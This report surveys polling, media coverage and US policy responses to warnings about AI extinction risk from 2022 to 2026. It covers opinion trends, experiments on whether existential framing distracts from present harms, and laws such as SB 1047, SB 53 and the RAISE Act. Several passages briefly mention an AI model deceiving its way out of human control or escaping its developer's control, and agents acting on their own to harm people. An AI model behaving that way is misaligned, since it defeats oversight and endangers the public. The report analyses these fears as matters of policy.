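Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 42,853 English-language news articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries. They searched an online news database for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 AI-related keywords. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise the harmful effects. On 300 articles that a researcher had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions.

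GPT-4o found 47,731 harmful effects in 16,312 articles, 38% of the sample. Societal risks came up most often, followed by legal risks, harmful content and cognitive risks. Existential risks ranked fifth and environmental risks last.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, compared coverage of AI risks across countries and political leanings, using 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, which the study grouped together, were the most common, but they made up a substantially smaller share of coverage in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets stressed these harms most, while right-leaning outlets stressed misuse by malicious people. Both described the risks in politicised language. In earlier research on Britain,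 one study found that right-leaning papers focused on economics and national security while left-leaning ones focused on discrimination and privacy, but a later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong political divide.

These results suggest that extinction did not dominate news about AI's dangers in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. But the researchers could download only 26% of the articles selected for the larger study and 18% for the smaller one, partly because of paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented. Counting articles also doesn't measure how many people read each one, and both studies ended before Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post.

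### When opinion changed

Most polls on AI measure opinion at only one point in time, as Our World in Data points out, and different pollsters rarely ask the same question. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has asked, in nearly the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited, as reported in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

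| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the increase among all adults came between the second survey and the third, from 18 December 2022 to 31 July 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew changed the question's wording slightly after 2021 but not after 2022, so the wording cannot explain this increase. In those seven months, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. OpenAI also released GPT-4, and many people tried ChatGPT for the first time. Pew did not repeat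 the question during this period, so its figures cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products.

Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell and then partly recovered. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov, a polling company, that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By December 2024, YouGov's figure had fallen to 36%, MarketingProfs reports. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). The warnings continued after 2023, so even if they caused the early fear, they did not keep it at that level.

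The Bentley-Gallup survey shows a similar dip. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. General unease about AI has been steadier than the belief that it does more harm than good or could kill everyone.

There is also a growing political divide that the national figures do not show. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

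### The polls of autumn 2026

In the weeks after Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% thought too slowly. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that it was developing too quickly. The margin of error for the full sample was 2.9 percentage points.

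Most Americans who want to restrain AI do not want to end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. A larger share, 86%, wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, including the executives issuing the warnings.

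Much of this opinion predates the September warnings. In May, YouGov (2026) had already found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. The AP-NORC figure is lower, so it gives no sign of a surge in concern, but it does not prove that concern had fallen because the two polls used different questions.

### How wording changes the answer

The answers a poll offers can make the public look more or less alarmed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. The only other option was to develop it quickly and accept mistakes, so people who liked the current pace or had no opinion had to pick a side. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 survey that let people say the pace was fine or that they were unsure. In that survey, 49% thought the pace was too fast, 30% thought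 it was fine and 19% were unsure.

Polls about extinction vary even more. In June 2026, 27% of voters called it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. In September, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reported a poll from two weeks earlier in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would call it unlikely but could still be very concerned.

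Naming a danger also makes it seem larger. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were. Extinction by nuclear weapons is only one kind of extinction, so concern about it should not be higher. Any poll that asks specifically about extinction from AI probably inflates concern in the same way.

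Many people also have no settled view. A YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025 asked 1,770 adults to judge several predictions about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% in the same poll thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% therefore agreed with both predictions, which are hard to reconcile.

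### Why extinction ranks below jobs

Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes The Argument magazine's June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters. While 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll found that 25% of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, which means they were hardly more likely to name AI than other voters.

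The title goes too far, because someone with three serious worries has to leave one out. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Lost work is easier to picture. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway. He also mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator* in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

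A sense of helplessness may explain part of the gap. Voters can support a candidate who promises to protect truckers, but few candidates offer a credible plan to prevent extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Other present harms also worry more people than extinction does. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. Among nine threats to human survival, AI ranked fifth in April 2023, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

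### Researchers and Anthropic's staff

AI researchers take extinction seriously too. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, the same as in the group's 2022 survey. The mean was 16.2%, much higher than the median because a minority gave very large estimates. Pollsters usually ask the public whether extinction is likely or worrying, not how probable it is, so it is hard to tell whether researchers fear it more than the public does.

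AI experts and the public disagree about how AI will affect work. Pew found that 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to change the way people work for the better over the next two decades (The Next Web, 2026). The experts may understand the technology better, but many of them also work in a field that AI has made richer.

*The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, compared the company's staff with American adults using surveys from that August. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff who expect much more powerful systems within four years have a reason for immediate alarm that most of the public does not share. They also own shares in Anthropic, which will be worth more if they are right,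 and people who expected little from AI were less likely to take jobs there.

### What moved opinion

Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a poll taken after the September warnings, so it is weak evidence that they frightened anybody. Many of those people may have been concerned already. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. When Quinnipiac asked the same question at the end of September, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the figure was 53%.

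Answers to that question therefore changed most before the autumn warnings. But somebody might come to fear extinction without expecting more harm in daily life, and their answer would stay the same. Opposite shifts in opinion can also cancel out. Donald Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, which may have reassured some Republicans while the warnings alarmed Democrats. A week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

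Fear about jobs explains the recent rise in young people's concern better than the warnings do. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16 points. Across Pew's four age groups, concern rose most where the share expecting job losses rose most. Among people aged 50 to 64, whose views about jobs changed least, concern fell by nine points. Four groups are too few to prove a cause, and people who come to dislike AI may then become more likely to expect job losses. But warnings of extinction reached every age group, so they do not easily explain why concern rose among the young and fell among people aged 50 to 64.

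How using AI affects people's views of it is less clear. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Use may not cause this concern, because younger people are more likely both to use chatbots and to worry about extinction. By June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. People can evidently find current AI tools useful and still fear future ones. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of chatbot users found the tools at least somewhat helpful.

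Security incidents and data centres probably added to public concern in 2026, but the polls do not show how much. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The Hugging Face attack was an example of the second danger, but the poll suggests that it had not displaced the older fear of criminals and hostile governments. Data centres became an issue in major political races, and opposition to them gives people a reason to distrust AI companies even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

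### Whether warnings persuade

In April 2023, YouGov ran a simple experiment that could isolate the effect of a warning, as ordinary polls cannot. It randomly divided 1,000 people among three versions of a question about a six-month pause. When the question didn't mention the open letter, 57% supported a pause. When the question added that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity", 61% did. A third version also quoted the letter's critics, and 60% supported a pause.

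With about 330 people in each group, a difference of less than seven points could easily be due to chance. The test therefore rules out a very large effect from one sentence but not a modest one. Many participants had probably already heard of the letter, which would make another mention less persuasive.

A longer warning changed more minds at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause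 extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The median answer was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% afterwards. This exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median could only move by a whole range. Kestin and Soares estimate that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

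| Previous knowledge of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers were the easiest to persuade, as one would expect if an argument has its greatest effect the first time someone hears it. Only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to show much about experts in general.

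This audience was unrepresentative of the public. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk, and although the answers were anonymous, people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

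The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from Soares's arguments and how much from spending an hour thinking about the subject. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did use comparison groups in their randomised experiments, and also found that reading about catastrophic AI risks makes people more concerned about them. Neither result shows how long the concern lasts. The survey at Harvard ended that evening, and YouGov's figure for fear of extinction fell by ten points in the twenty months after the pause letter.

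## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings think these draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses the big AI companies of doing this on purpose, by filling public debate with "potential future risks" when they face regulation. One can test whether the warnings have this effect without knowing anybody's motives, but the claim has three versions, which need different evidence:

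1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. Newspapers and legislatures give present harms less time.
3. Money and staff move away from work on present harms.

### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi tested how talk of extinction affects individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June. Nobody took part twice, and each sample was balanced by gender and political ideology.

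One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present dangers, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants in the February study then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how ratings differed between people who had read about extinction and the control group.

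| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
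| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing many hypotheses at once, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. By that standard, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, but only by 6% or 7% of the rating scale's range. It did not make them think AI less capable of causing present harms, and in February it made them think AI more capable of causing those harms. When the June experiment asked about capability on a ten-point scale, neither difference was statistically significant after the adjustment.

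One result favours the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment was larger, and its participants rated every harm instead of one of each kind chosen at random. It found no such fall, and any fall of more than about 0.2 points would be outside its margin of error. However, half of the May participants were British, so the effect may differ between countries.

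In the June experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs worried them most, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Extinction would be far worse than a biased decision, so these ratings probably do not show which one people would choose to prevent.

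Participants in the experiments read only five headlines, whereas the critics object to years of coverage, and by 2024 even the control group had probably seen many warnings of both kinds. The ratings also measure how much people worry, not which worry they put first. Fear of extinction rose slightly more than concern about present harms, so the gap between them narrowed, which could matter to somebody with time for only one cause. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the finding in more cautious terms than the paper's title, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

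### What people act on

People can worry about a harm without acting on it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay urging campaigners to change their message, describes a trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental damage scored 100, lost work 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

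*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that messages about extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most.

If warnings about extinction move so few people to act, they are unlikely to draw many away from campaigns about present harms. They may instead hurt the campaigns that issue them, since opening with extinction probably recruits fewer people than opening with jobs.

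### News coverage and public interest

Newspapers have limited space, so coverage of extinction could displace other subjects even if readers can worry about both. In the news articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, existential risks accounted for 6.7% of North American coverage and societal risks for 50.9%. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. These figures cannot show what newspapers would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction.

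*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) addresses the question more directly by comparing coverage over time. It examined 74 opinion articles about AI that leading Swedish newspapers had published by October 2023. The articles emphasised concrete, short-term risks more from 2022 onwards, the opposite of what the critics would expect. But the sample is small, and because the three coders divided up the articles, the results depend heavily on individual judgement.

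Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis from late 2023 against the distraction argument. It compared public interest before and after that spring's warnings. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings than before, and Google searches for "AI ethics" rose.

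Interest in every aspect of AI was growing that year, so the analysis used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the general trend. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, but searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The author treated copyright as the only possible case of distraction, but the fall for "AI ethics" was also larger than its margin of error.

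The model is weak evidence for either side. It assumes that no outside event affected both kinds of search, but a single television interview about AI could easily have done so. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

### What legislatures discuss

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of AI committees in 18 American states. All but one appeared after ChatGPT's launch, so most of their writers could have heard the warnings. Eleven reports mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 48% of the research documents used for comparison mentioned it.

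These reports also gave little attention to many present harms. Only three mentioned environmental damage, and only three mentioned the concentration of power or the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Talk of extinction cannot have crowded these subjects out, because the reports hardly discussed it. Enthusiasm for AI is a better explanation, since the committees discussed its benefits in more depth than its risks. Some committees also relied heavily on the industry. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and three from civic groups.

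Federal documents fit the critics' description slightly better. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used an AI model's classification of 684 laws, bills, orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, reliability and failures of governance came up more often than most social, economic and environmental risks. But insecure and unreliable systems also do harm now, so this comparison does not separate present harms from future ones. The study also pools six years of documents, so it cannot show whether attention to one risk fell as attention to another rose.

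Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined a US Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This supports the complaint that AI companies dominate the debate, but extinction warnings may not be the reason. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, although they usually played risks down.

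*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments outside the United States. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. Lawmakers have discussed this harm, but a study limited to work cannot show whether talk of extinction reduced the time spent on it in other debates.

The clearest example of competition for time is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part, but it left less of the summit's time for people concerned about discrimination.

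### Where money and staff go

The 2023 analysis also looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of groups that work on present harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the spring's warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The annual amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say how many years the money would cover.

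Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her own group's grants show no such shift. But foundations often take months to decide, so Ford may have chosen the August grants before the warnings. The figures also cover only a handful of groups, stop in 2023 and exclude money for work on extinction. Work on present harms and work on extinction could both have grown while the gap between them widened.

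Competition between work on extinction and work on present harms is most plausible over staff. A foundation can raise its budget, but a researcher who takes a full-time job studying how to control superintelligence cannot also spend the week investigating biased hiring software. Measuring the effect would require finding out what such researchers would otherwise have done. Some would have studied present harms, but others might never have worked on AI's dangers.

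### When one worry helps the other

Fear of extinction may also draw attention to present harms by making AI impossible for politicians to ignore. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of warnings about extinction, and it addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's legislature spent much effort on SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, but it also passed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. Swoboda and colleagues note that the governor signed those bills and vetoed SB 1047, partly because it overlooked smaller models that could do as much harm.

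These cases show that lawmakers can address extinction and present harms at the same time. They do not prove that warnings about extinction helped produce the laws on present harms, because ChatGPT might have led to the same laws without those warnings.

In 2025 Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", both for individuals and for the coalitions that influence policy. He said that since Biden's order, campaigners on each side had often benefited from the other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His concession carries some weight because he still disagrees with those who fear an AI takeover.

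Some campaigners have cooperated directly. In February 2026 PauseAI's British branch marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organisers' own account, about 300 people came, half from each group.

According to the same account, PauseAI UK considers job losses and autonomous weapons important in themselves, but also "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". It deliberately presents itself as a movement about future AI. This gives critics some reason for caution, since a partner mainly concerned with discrimination could reasonably wonder how long the alliance would last if the two groups had to choose between bills.

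### A legislature's limited time

The critics' best answer is that a person can fear both extinction and fraud, but a legislative committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. But it says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

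This answer is right about the limit, but the time spent on extinction may come from something other than present harms. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Alarm about extinction then leads it to hold ten, five of them on extinction. The share of hearings on present harms falls from 100% to 50%, but their number rises from four to five. If the committee had instead kept to four hearings and given two to extinction, the share would have fallen by the same amount, but the number would have halved. The share alone therefore doesn't show whether the committee held fewer hearings on present harms.

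To settle the question, researchers would need monthly counts of hearings, bills and staff time on each subject before and after a sudden warning. September 2026 is a good test because, as Solender reported, members of Congress reacted within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Researchers could list the bills on deepfakes, discrimination and fraud that were pending on 8 September, then check whether fewer of them advanced than in the same months of earlier election years. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also affected the agenda that autumn, so it would also help to compare states whose lawmakers took up the warnings with states whose lawmakers did not. To track money and staff, researchers would need every large funder's grants by subject and the career histories of the people those grants paid.

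## What the warnings changed in American law and policy

Members of Congress reacted to the warnings of September 2026 within days, but by early December they had passed no law to restrain frontier models. Three states had passed one, two presidents had signed executive orders, and AI companies had twice made promises at the White House. To find out which of these policies the warnings helped to cause, one can ask four questions about each:

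1. Did the policy follow the warning?
2. Do its text or its authors cite the warning?
3. Did the people who gave the warning help to write it?
4. Would something else explain it?

The timing of a policy is weak evidence that a warning led to it, because somebody was warning about AI in almost every month after ChatGPT's launch. A citation of the warning is better evidence, though officials can quote a famous letter to justify something they already wanted. If the people who gave the warning helped draft the policy, that is stronger evidence that they influenced at least its contents. We can rarely be certain whether a policy would have happened without the warnings, because nobody can observe that alternative.

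### The hearings, the promises and Biden's order

Sam Altman called for AI licensing at a Senate hearing eight weeks after the pause letter. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, also testified. In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, then published a plan for an independent body to license the most capable models. The plan, which remained a proposal, closely resembled what Altman had requested. The senators also had their own reason to act. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

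The White House moved faster, calling in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. President Biden met AI experts in San Francisco in June, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which also describes the May meeting. On 21 July seven companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, let outsiders look for flaws, protect their models' weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more joined in September. The promises had no legal force, and O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that nothing in them specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

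Several people who had given the warnings ran the companies that made these promises, so they directly influenced the terms. But the administration was working on AI before ChatGPT existed. In October 2022 it published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. The warnings of spring 2023 therefore explain the new attention to biological weapons and stolen models better than they explain why the White House acted on AI.

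Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level no known model had reached. They also had to report the results of their safety tests. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train very powerful models. Most of the rest of the order required government agencies to write guidance on matters such as discrimination, jobs and the labelling of AI-generated content.

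The order does not mention extinction, but the dangers it lists include a model that evades human control through deception, a fear that campaigners had made familiar. *Politico* reported that December that RAND, a policy institute, had helped draft the reporting rules. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI catastrophe. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

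The warnings probably prompted the order's rules on powerful models, since no accident with such a model had happened yet. The order's parts on bias and jobs continued earlier work.

### SB 1047 and the state laws

The warnings influenced California's SB 1047 more than any other bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its official sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Encode Justice, a youth campaign. The bill opened with a warning about AI that could help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

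The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it.

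Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill covered models based on their cost, not on whether they were used where mistakes could be dangerous, and that this might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill and became one of the group's leaders. The group's June 2025 report recommended making companies disclose more about their models, and State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow its advice. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

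SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not punish employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a first violation that caused harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

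New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold as California's, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

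SB 315 in Illinois takes effect on the same day and places similar duties on large developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. Illinois's governor signed it in July 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos, but its approach came from the two earlier laws.

People who had warned about AI helped with these laws too. Encode sponsored SB 53, and Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three. State legislators have proposed hundreds of bills on AI, and that broad interest explains why California passed an AI law, but not why it passed this one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes harm from a model that escapes its developer's control.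 No voter had experienced such an escape when Newsom signed the law, so the idea almost certainly came from the warnings.

### Repeal, and attempts to override the states

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that year's budget bill. It argued that 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

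In December 2025 Trump tried again by executive order. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too burdensome, and the administration considered using federal money to press states to drop them, as 高 (2026) recounts in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every such move since then. It contends that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California's law stayed in force despite the order.

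In June 2026, a draft bill in Congress from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to override for three years state laws on how companies develop AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In return, the 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have subjected the largest developers to audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

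The audits suggest that the warnings had some effect even on people who wanted to limit state regulation. In 2025 they proposed a moratorium that would have replaced state laws with nothing, but a year later they felt they had to offer federal safety checks in a similar proposal. However, Anthropic had disclosed Mythos's capabilities two months before the draft appeared, and that disclosure may have had more to do with the change than the warnings did.

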